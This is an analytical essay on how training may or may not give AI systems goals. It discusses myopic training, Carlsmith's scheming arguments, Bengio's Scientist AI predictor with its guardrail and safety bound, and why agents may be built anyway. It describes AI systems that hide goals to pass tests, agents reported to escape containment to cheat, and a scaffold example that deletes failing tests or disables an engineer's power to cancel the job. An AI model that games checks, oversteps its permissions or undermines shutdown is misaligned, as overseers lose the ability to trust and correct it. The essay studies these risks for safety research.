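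Demski acknowledges that the argument weakens if a planner forms inside the network. The planner can both make the sacrifice and collect the benefit, and simpler parts can't easily compete with it. In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai raised the separate concern that a myopic system could still tamper with its current score, perhaps by overwriting the computer memory that holds it. Another participant thought a network was unlikely to learn such a goal, because representing it requires a detailed model of the computer.

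Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changes to the training procedure could undo myopia. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

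Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 1/2 but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. A myopic agent should still defect, and agents trained by a standard method with $\gamma=0$ did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many of the agents then learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still had a discount factor of zero. At each comparison, an agent that has been cooperating is earning 0 and one that has been defecting is earning −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made cooperation more likely.

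Even without an outer loop, agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action brings, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with $\gamma=0$. They usually repeated their last action, so they tended to cooperate when earlier cooperation had raised their reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what its readers liked. With the outer loop, the recommender learned to predict clicks more accurately, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely restored myopia in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well for the recommender.

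The agents were tiny, and Carlsmith notes that outer loops may influence models much more weakly than the updates inside them do. Still, a company could create an outer loop without meaning to. It might train twenty repair systems myopically, keep the one whose projects were going best after a month, and build the next generation from it. To keep the horizon short, the company would have to choose between models without looking at long-term results, which are what its customers care about.

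### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if the horizon is short, it limits only what training directly rewards. Carlsmith's report is mainly about *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, one about what happens after the episode ends.

Suppose a developer rewards a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. The system might learn to want as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or as many as possible ever. It could earn the same reward with either goal, especially if it never had to choose between coins now and coins later. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now.

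Carlsmith gives several reasons why such goals might arise. Goals don't automatically come with time limits, so a system given five minutes for a mathematics problem may just have the goal of solving it. A system may also measure time in words or simulated moves, which needn't correspond to a fixed amount of real time. And a network that starts with vague inclinations might later organise them into a more coherent goal with no end date, although people who think hard about what they want often choose to focus on the near future.

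The main reply is that a system that cares about later episodes loses reward in the current one. If a system has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and instead writes a letter urging humanity to solve it within a century, it gets no reward, and training discourages whatever made it write the letter. Developers can also test for such goals. For example, they could offer a system trained to collect coins the chance to give up coins now for many more in a later episode, and train it to refuse.

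This reply is persuasive for a goal that regularly leads the system to give up reward. It is much weaker when the goal and the reward never conflict, or when the system loses so little reward that training leaves the goal in place. It also depends on the system not understanding its situation. Once the coin collector knows that accepting the trade would lead developers to change its goal, it may refuse in order to get more coins in the long run, and so pass the test because of the goal the test was meant to find.

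Training might even make a system's goals longer-term. A system that understands its training might have a short-term curiosity that sometimes lowers its reward. If it came to care about satisfying that curiosity over many years, it might behave perfectly for now to avoid being changed, and so get more reward. But training works through tiny adjustments, each of which must usually improve the reward. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of a man who wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule out the equivalent in a network, because people have also wrongly thought that eyes couldn't evolve through small improvements.

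A schemer may also be worse at its job. *New report*, Carlsmith's summary of his report, notes that a schemer has to do extra reasoning about why good behaviour serves its goal and when to stop behaving well. The disadvantage could be larger if goals and skills are mixed together. Carlsmith imagines an animal lover who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. However hard he tries, he will probably do the work less efficiently than someone who enjoys it. For short requests, a system could do well mostly through good habits, whereas scheming takes long-range planning that the requests don't require. That seems a good reason to expect less scheming from short-horizon training, though not a guarantee.

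MONA complicates the reply about wasted reward, because each step is in effect its own episode. If a repair system aims to get the project finished, and not just to get its current edit approved, it already has a beyond-episode goal. Pursuing that goal needn't waste any reward, because the engineer approves of edits that she expects to help finish the project.

Carlsmith describes the same effect in a company that rewards a system whenever its actions seem likely to raise long-term profit. The system might learn to care about the company's assessments, or about long-term profit itself. He adds that assessments are a less precise guide than results. The company may see that an action will probably make money in three years but not that it will also harm other people, so it may approve actions that serve a goal it doesn't want. Approval in MONA can therefore teach a system long-term goals as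 well as long-term usefulness, and the overseer can train away only the goals that lead to actions she dislikes.

### What a short horizon costs

Ordinary reinforcement learning also has trouble with very long tasks, as Shah noted about training an AI chief executive. Suppose training takes 10,000 attempts and a company can run 1,000 at a time. Training takes ten weeks if each attempt lasts a week, but ten years if each lasts a year. Carlsmith suggests developers might instead build agents out of models trained on shorter tasks. Developers would therefore lose little by using MONA for a year-long task, because they wouldn't have trained on the results anyway.

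MONA should also lose little performance on routine software repairs, since an engineer can usually tell whether an edit is sensible. It loses the most on tasks that take days or weeks, where results arrive soon enough to train on but nobody can say in advance which early steps will matter. A research system trained on results might learn that a certain odd experiment tends to prove useful three weeks later. Under MONA, it would learn this only if somebody could see why the experiment was worth doing. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

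They also prove that a short horizon doesn't have to limit a system to human performance. Suppose the engineer could accurately estimate how well she would do after each possible edit. A MONA agent that always chose the edit with the best estimate would do at least as well as she would, and often better, because it would avoid her lapses. A perfect imitator would only match her. If the estimates assumed the best possible later edits instead of hers, the agent would perform as well as any agent could. But the proofs require accurate estimates, and the pilot runs with learned approval suggest that these may be hard to get.

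A developer could compromise by giving each action credit for the next few steps and relying on approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually makes a system more capable and more likely to cheat, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because an attractive second step leads to a terrible outcome. Because of such exceptions, they can't prove that a short horizon prevents cheating that takes many steps, since a system may begin it for some other reason.

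The developer must also decide what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided that the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it. That might be an afternoon's work for a weak system, but only a very short command for one far more capable than its overseer. Steps that short would make training and supervision slow.

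Many short steps can add up to a long-horizon system, and the overseer's approval is meant to make this possible. A repair system trained with MONA could work for weeks, make a new plan after each setback and finish the project, so it would be goal-directed by Soares's criterion. Shah's assistant planned for only a day and left the long-term direction to a person, whereas MONA trains the overseer's foresight into the system, which can then use it without her. If she approved of stopping whenever somebody cancelled a project, training would favour that too, which is an advantage over rewarding only finished projects.

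Someone can still approve every step without approving the overall result. An engineer might accept 300 small requests for access to files and servers, each with a sensible reason, without deciding that one system should have access to everything. She could prevent this by checking what the system can already access before she approves each request. But she would have to keep track of the whole project, which would take more of her time the longer it ran.

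## Training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Under MONA, an overseer approves of an action because of what she expects it to achieve, so training on her approval can still teach a system to pursue results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to take both results and approval out of training. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal, to build an AI whose core only estimates how likely statements are to be true. The design, called Scientist AI, is the most explicit attempt to remove goals by changing how a system learns.

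Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger of current systems to *implicit agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect from what the system says. They think ordinary training encourages it in two ways. Pretraining on human writing can pass on human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. For example, if an engineer gives higher marks to a system that calls her repair plan brilliant, training teaches the system to please her, whether or not the plan is good.

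Flattery is a fairly mild example. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions available to a system. They want a highly intelligent system with few affordances and very little goal-directedness. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but a classifier trained with one class artificially counted double does.

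### Marking claims and facts

Suppose an engineer on the software project writes, "The fault is in the database." An ordinary language model learns to write such sentences where engineers would. LawZero would record that this engineer wrote those words in the bug tracker on 3 March, which is true even if she was wrong about the database. Bengio and colleagues call this *contextualization*. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results go into the training data as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as somebody's claim. Whether the database is at fault becomes a *latent variable*, a statement whose truth the predictor has to infer because nobody has recorded it.

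Suppose the database is at fault in 30% of similar cases. This engineer blames it 80% of the time when it is at fault and 20% of the time when it isn't. The probability that she is right is then

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}\approx 0.63$$

If an equally reliable colleague reached the same conclusion independently, the probability would rise to about 0.87, but it wouldn't rise if he had only read her note and repeated it. The source and date of each claim therefore matter. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to reproduce that claim, while a predictor trained on marked text should mainly learn more about the people who write such pages.

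The predictor, $Q$, is a network trained to do this kind of inference for any statement $y$ in any context $x$. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is the fixed set of $n$ marked records and $P_0$ is the prior, a starting distribution over possible causal models of the world that favours short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly. Training lowers a measure of error $J(Q)$ that reaches zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and not on what the answers bring about. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong.

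Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question, such as "the disk was full that night". $Q$ gives each statement a probability, and averaging over several explanations gives a more considered answer. Whenever somebody has claimed $x$, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that $x$ is true. This is meant to stop $Q$ from answering a question about the database by predicting what engineers would say.

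Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that most writing consists of claims, so $Q$ may never learn to handle plain factual questions outside science and mathematics. They reply that the truth of a claim usually helps explain why people made it, and that one fact can explain many claims by different people. They say this is an assumption of their framework that researchers must test. Another objection is that some claims, such as moral ones, may be neither true nor false. They answer that "she said that torture is wrong" is true or false on any view of ethics, but they don't promise that the predictor will find the moral truth.

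A more practical problem is that Bengio and colleagues give requirements for marking text, but no algorithm that does it. Facts will often be hard to separate from claims. Their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which astronomers had to infer from observations. The predictor also still needs to model a person's goals when a sentence is marked as that person's claim, so Wei Dai's objection about imitators still applies to the computation inside the predictor.

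### Withholding an answer

$Q$ only supplies probabilities. A scaffold decides whether to release them, using $Q$ itself as a guardrail. Let $H$ be some harmful event chosen by the designers, and let $\operatorname{logit} p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Before releasing an answer $q$, the scaffold calculates

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release nothing})$$

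and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. $Q$ puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets only the word "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7.

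The guardrail is designed to favor some outcomes over others. Bengio and colleagues accept this because designers write that preference into code that people can inspect, and the predictor never learns it in training. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. But if a hospital needs a forecast to decide whom to treat, withholding it may be riskier than giving it, and they say such cases need a separate analysis.

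### A forecast that causes a bank run

Even a system that cares only about accuracy might learn to change the world, because some forecasts make themselves true. Suppose a troubled bank has a 10% chance of failing if its depositors leave their money in it. If a trusted forecaster publishes a figure above 50%, they rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails 99% of the time. A forecast of 10% is then correct once published, but so is a forecast of 99%. In general, a published forecast is self-consistent if

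$$q=Q(\text{the bank fails}\mid do(\text{publish }q))$$

where $do$ means that somebody brings the publication about, as opposed to merely observing it.

Suppose a developer trains a predictor by publishing its forecasts and then scoring them against what happens, using the same logarithmic score as in pretraining.

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank then fails | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
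| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 99% | 99% | −0.06 |

The predictor scores better by causing the bank run, because near-certain failure is easier to predict than probable survival. Over many such cases, training could teach it to make the world more predictable, even though nobody rewarded it for ruining banks. A short horizon wouldn't prevent this, because each forecast is scored separately and the predictor can improve its score without a long-term plan.

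Now suppose the developer trains the predictor only on old records of banks, published forecasts about them, and what happened to them. Its predictions can't change whether a bank failed in 1931, so it can't improve its score by causing a run, only by describing the records better. It can still learn from these records that alarming forecasts cause runs, and correctly predict that a bank's chance of failure is 10% if somebody publishes a forecast of 10%, and 99% if somebody publishes 99%.

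Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking questions of this hypothetical kind throughout training, but say getting accurate answers is still an open problem. One reason is that the records can't include the effects of forecasts the new system hasn't yet published. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect results, and adding records of these situations to the data.

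The system still needs a way to choose which self-consistent forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the scaffold, under an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the less certain forecast, both rules choose 10% here. But a sounder bank might fail 1% of the time if depositors stay calm and 90% of the time after a run. The less certain forecast would then be 90%, and publishing it would cause the run, so an openly stated preference for avoiding harm seems better.

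### Consequence invariance

Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of deployed outputs never influence which predictor it selects. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out publishing forecasts from twenty versions of the predictor and keeping the most accurate version. That selection would be an outer loop like the one that removed myopia in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers may later add what happened after a forecast to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, but only as another record for the predictor to explain.

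Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $\sigma$ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that $Q$ becomes after this swap, and $T(Q\to Q')$ for the probability that a training step turns $Q$ into $Q'$. The definition requires that

$$T(Q\to Q')=T(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')$$

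If two predictors differ only by such a swap, training must treat them alike, so it can't favour one because of the future that predictor brings about.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is self-fulfilling. A predictor could steer the marker to position +10 by forecasting that a step right is likely whenever the marker is below 10 and that a step left is likely whenever it is above. Swapping left and right makes this predictor steer to −10 instead. If the swap leaves a predictor unchanged, its forecasts at mirrored positions must mirror each other, so it can't steer to +10 from every starting position. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

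This definition gives little protection in the bank case, because no permitted rearrangement can swap failure for survival unless the two are equally likely given the past, and usually they aren't. The protection comes from the simpler rule against scoring a predictor on what its published forecasts cause. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between this rule and the formal definition needs more work, and that outsiders would struggle to test whether a system's training satisfied the definition.

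### The safety bound

A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the ideal scientist it is trained to resemble has none either. But the network might acquire some during training, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to emerge at any step.

They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering at all. $H$ might be that the system has made it harder for people to inspect it or shut it down. To judge the risk, they use the exact posterior $P_n$, since nobody knows the true probabilities. They then sort all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same error $J$. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks are randomly initialised,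 and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one in a trillion predictors in any band were dangerous at the start, and training raised that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

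The proof is short. Every predictor falls in some band. In each band, the dangerous share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands can't be larger. All the difficulty is in the assumptions:

1. The harm requires many coordinated mistakes, or very large ones, so a predictor is unlikely to cause it by chance.
2. Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of error, which makes $R_{\text{shell}}$ small.
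3. Training does not seek them out, which keeps $C_{\text{bad}}$ small.
4. Training includes enough questions about the harm.
5. The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of deployment.
6. Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards harm.
7. The scaffold makes its choices by explicit, audited rules.

The assumption about the exact posterior is stronger than it looks, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and can miss small increases in risk that add up. If each of 300 answers raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.01, and these increases accumulate, a risk that started at 1% ends at about 17%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment, but leave the details for later.

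To show why dangerous predictors should be rare, they imagine $Q$ guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require $Q$ to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, independently of the other mistakes, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

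Bengio and colleagues also argue geometrically that dangerous predictors would be rare. Suppose predictors at a given level of error differ in a billion independent directions, 10,000 of which matter for the harm. If errors were equally likely to point in every direction, the harmful directions would receive on average 0.001% of the total squared error. If a predictor had to put 1% of its squared error there to be dangerous, the share of dangerous predictors would be below $e^{-29{,}000{,}000}$. But errors may not be spread so evenly, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors vary most.

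Mistakes in a trained network may also share a cause. A predictor that never learned how people come to depend on a chatbot might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one gap. A planner hidden in the network could also approve them all deliberately. The probability of all 10,000 mistakes would then be close to the probability of their shared cause, which could be much higher than $10^{-20000}$.

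Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether the pattern comes from a planner or from ordinary error, because it must be rare among predictors at that level of error and training has no direct signal for finding it. The lack of a direct signal is a good answer to the fear that training rewards harm. But if planning helps a network predict well, training could make networks with planners more common without rewarding any harm they do. $C_{\text{bad}}$ would then be large, and the theorem would still be true but no longer reassuring. Cohen and Hutter give reasons to doubt that such a planner would survive training, but the theorem doesn't prove them.

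The numbers are also hard to check. $R_{\text{shell}}$ depends partly on randomly initialised networks that happen to be as accurate as trained ones, and nobody will find many of those by sampling. Bengio and colleagues say neither constant can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors at a given level of error. Finding many would disprove a claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

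Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the assumption about training, and it doesn't require $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small. With enough computation, $Q$ approaches $P_n$, so if $P_n$ is safe behind the guardrail, the fully trained predictor will be too. The result doesn't guarantee the safety of a network that has had only a realistic amount of training.

The bound doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or deliberate misuse of the predictor. The posterior itself may miss a hazard that the records barely cover. Bengio and colleagues also leave out hostile queries, the safety of agents built around the predictor, and deployments in which several predictors interact.

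### Knowledge the predictor doesn't reveal

If a network's weights contain knowledge that never reaches its answers, honest-looking answers are weak evidence that it is honest. Getting a network to reveal such knowledge is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into words and $Q$ must give each statement a probability consistent with those of the other statements. A planner that misled the guardrail would have to show up in an explanation or make errors that training penalises. They admit that some knowledge may not fit into words and rely on the safety bound for that case.

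A summary of an earlier talk by Bengio, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people can trust it when it is very confident. The 2026 paper makes a more limited mathematical claim, that the share of questions on which $Q$ is confident but the exact posterior isn't should shrink towards zero as training continues. Even a tiny share could include the few questions on which a disaster depends.

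Christiano's worry that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings plan to corrupt its data also applies here. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the hypothesis became likely, people could find it by querying the predictor, and the higher estimated risk would make the guardrail more cautious. This answer works well for a hypothesis the predictor can state, but less well for one hidden in its weights.

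Independent critics have mostly discussed earlier versions of the proposal. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that Bengio's method falls short in theory and in practice. It also raises a philosophical difficulty with the idea that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 paper addresses at least part of this objection, since $Q$ now has to predict the effects of its own published answers, as it would have to for the bank.

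Another reader of the earlier proposal worried that selecting for accuracy could produce an agent, and that a system without feedback from the world would make more errors over time. Retraining on new records should help with the errors. The worry about accuracy is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a good enough predictor ends up steering, and the bound addresses it only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small.

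### What LawZero has built

The 2026 paper is theoretical and has no experiments comparing the predictor with ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor need not be less capable than a language model, because marking text adds information and removes none. Someone could recover ordinary next-word predictions by querying $Q$ for the probability of each continuation of a document. They describe this as a requirement for a working system and say they haven't verified it. Even if it holds in principle, $Q$ might need much more computation to reach the same accuracy.

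In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scales. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), a promotional article, says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used to check actions by other companies' AI systems and block those that seem too risky.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. But Robert Wiblin, who hosted the interview, writes in his summary that full-scale training from scratch would be expensive and that LawZero has raised about $35 million. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes to demonstrate the method first, then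 persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models.

A test that needs less compute would be to further train an existing language model with the new objective and marked text. Bengio and colleagues suggest this as a source of evidence, but their design starts from a random network, whereas an existing model would already have learned from unmarked human writing. A test from scratch could use the invented documents about badly behaved AI from Tice and colleagues' work. Researchers could train one small model on the documents as they are and another on versions that mark every statement as somebody's claim, then see whether the marking stops the model from picking up the bad behaviour.

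## Whether agents would be built anyway

If LawZero built a predictor that had no goals and was as capable as the leading models, it would show that agency is avoidable in principle. Other companies could still train agents, and LawZero's own customers could make the predictor part of one. For this reason, many people who accept that goals come from training expect powerful goal-directed AI anyway, even though they think developers can leave agency out of a particular system.

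The claim that someone would build agents anyway is much easier to defend than the claim that hard tasks produce goals under any training. It can be true even if a system without goals could do everything an agent can, as long as agents do some of it faster or more cheaply and at least one capable developer wants that advantage. If 20 developers could each build a dangerous agent, and each independently had a 95% chance of deciding not to, the chance that none of them would build one is only about 36%. Real developers don't decide independently, though, and a law or a frightening accident could change all their minds at once.

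### What an agent gains by acting

Gwern Branwen gave the best-known version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He was answering people, including Karnofsky, who hoped to confine AI to giving information. Karnofsky had compared two kinds of program, both of which calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A *tool* then shows the user that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an *agent* carries it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, like Google Maps. Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools because they will be better at both acting and learning.

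A person who must approve every action slows the work down. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest $s$ times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much they gain by speeding up one part of a process. Suppose an engineer's checks take up 10% of the time on the software project, and an AI does everything else 100 times faster. The project then goes about nine times faster, and her checks take up 92% of the time that is left. A better AI would now gain the company almost nothing, but removing the engineer would make the project another 12 times faster.

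The human may also become less useful as a checker. In advanced chess, where people compete with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, Branwen says, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

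Chess suits this argument unusually well because the program can't harm anybody on the way to winning. In software repair, an engineer who stops one disastrous command may save more time than all her checks take. People also aren't always the slowest part of the work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that AI can think of new ideas in biology very quickly, but that confirming them still takes as long as the experiments do. If a drug trial lasts two years, a week of human review adds only about 1% to the total time.

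Branwen argues that a system can learn much more from each piece of data if it chooses what to look at. Suppose the software project has 1,024 saved versions, and one of them introduced a fault that every later version shares. Testing versions at random would usually take hundreds of tests to find it. Testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, takes ten tests. Branwen cites a similar theoretical result. To reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ on a simple problem, a learner that takes whatever examples come along needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon$, while one that picks its own needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

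He also thinks that records of human experts leave dangerous gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records rarely show what happens after one, and a system trained only on those records may behave bizarrely in those situations. An agent that tries things for itself will soon learn what happens. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

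All this is good evidence that choosing helps with learning, but Branwen uses "agency" for some very modest kinds of choice. The search for the faulty version is a few lines of code and has no goal beyond finding it. He even counts attention mechanisms, which let a network give more weight to some parts of its input. As Cohen and Hutter argued, choosing what to compute next doesn't require a model of the outside world. Branwen is more persuasive about skills that a system can learn only by acting. For example, a robot arm moving at random would hardly ever grip anything, so a record of its movements would contain almost no successes to learn from.

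He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it will use its extra options on your behalf. An accountant who is given the power to sign cheques can still do everything she could before, but if she is dishonest, she can also use that power to steal from you.

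### Carlsmith's incentives

Carlsmith gave a more cautious list of incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The list concerns advanced systems that plan towards objectives and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. People might build such systems because they are useful, or because the available techniques make them the most efficient way to get something else. Such systems might also arise as an unwanted by-product of making AI more sophisticated.

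Carlsmith counts all of these as incentives, and explains why with an example. If people will pay for tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, carpenters have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with tables that didn't burn.

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the argument that agents are useful. Selling products, running experiments and winning wars all require predicting where different actions would lead and choosing between them, often in new situations with little room for trial and error. He adds that, because most useful tasks come with little training data, the best way to automate them may be to train a general planner that picks up new tasks quickly and then fine-tune it for each one. He also thinks that training a system only to predict text could produce planning inside it as a by-product, without the designers noticing.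 Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar.

The alternatives to outcome-based training mostly address cases where agency is an unwanted side effect. If a company wants accurate forecasts but gets a schemer because that is what cheap training produces, a better way of training forecasters solves its problem. But a forecaster without goals would not meet the needs of a company that wants a system to plan and act for it.

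Carlsmith is cautious about claiming that work needs an agent. He thinks people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need some ability for a task because humans use it. For example, the self-driving cars of the time had very little of the broad understanding of what is going on that one might have expected driving to require. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. The dangers of agents are also a reason to build something else. He says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that agents weren't uniquely useful.

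Genewein and colleagues, writing a few years later, reach a similar position. They think superhuman AI may not strictly need agency, and mention question-answering systems, Bengio's proposal and myopic training as ways to do without it. But human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers are under pressure to use less of it, and systems that receive less correction have to rely more on their own objectives. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the AI systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous agents. Arbel and colleagues make the commercial point more bluntly, writing that "capably agentic AIs are profitable AIs".

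None of these works measures the pressure to build agents. Doing so would require comparing what customers pay for an agent with what they pay for an equally capable system that stops and asks. Usefulness is still the most convincing reason to expect agents, mainly because companies are already selling them.

### Putting agency back

A developer can resist all this pressure and still see other people add agency to its system. The quickest way to do so is with a scaffold. Suppose a predictor $Q$ only gives honest probabilities. Ordinary code can list some possible next actions, ask $Q$ how likely each one is to lead to a goal $g$, and carry out the best:

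$$a^*=\arg\max_a\,Q(g\mid do(a),h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far. The code repeats this after every action, so if one approach fails, the next estimates take the failure into account. The combination steers towards $g$ and gets around obstacles, although nobody ever rewarded $Q$ for achieving anything. Suppose the goal is that all the tests in the software project pass by Friday, and $Q$ gives these estimates:

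| Next action | Chance that all the tests pass by Friday |
|---|---:|
| Start repairing the faults | 60% |
| Remove the engineer's power to cancel the job, then start repairing the faults | 65% |
| Delete the failing tests | 98% |

The scaffold deletes the tests. If its author has ruled that out, it removes the engineer's ability to cancel the job, because a cancelled job would miss the Friday deadline. $Q$ has done nothing except answer three questions accurately, and it has no goal of staying switched on. The instrumental goal comes from combining those answers with one line of code that picks the highest number.

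This is still better than having the same goal hidden in a network's weights. Anyone with access to the code can read the goal and change it, which was Christiano's point about prompts. A guardrail like LawZero's could also block the second and third actions, but whoever writes the scaffold decides whether to include it.

Carlsmith imagines such a system automating a chief executive's planning. One part generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The whole system pursues higher earnings, though none of its parts needs to have that goal. People could take over some of these jobs, including the oversight. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as the other parts get faster, because the people would increasingly limit the speed of the whole system,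 as Amdahl's law implies.

Anyone who has the system's weights can also fine-tune it with rewards for results, which can cost far less than building a comparable system from scratch. A network trained only to predict text already knows a lot about how people make plans and deceive each other. A developer can prevent this fine-tuning only by keeping the weights private, and only if nobody steals them and its own product team doesn't fine-tune the system the same way. The OLMo experiments suggest that the result need not be dangerous, though they did not use rewards for long tasks.

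Agency can return even if nobody tries to restore it. Suppose a company never rewards a model for results during training, but builds each new model with the recipe behind its previous bestseller. Customers prefer persistent models, which keep working until the job is finished. If these models start with a tenth of the market, and their sales grow 10% faster than those of other models in each generation, they will have half the market after about 23 generations. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect when an outer loop undid their agents' myopia.

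Market selection alone is weak because each choice conveys little information. Picking the best of 20 models provides at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of guidance, while training adjusts billions of weights many thousands of times. Market selection could hardly produce an elaborate hidden plan from nothing, but it can favour a tendency that some models already have. A company's employees can also notice what sells and train for it directly. Branwen cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning.

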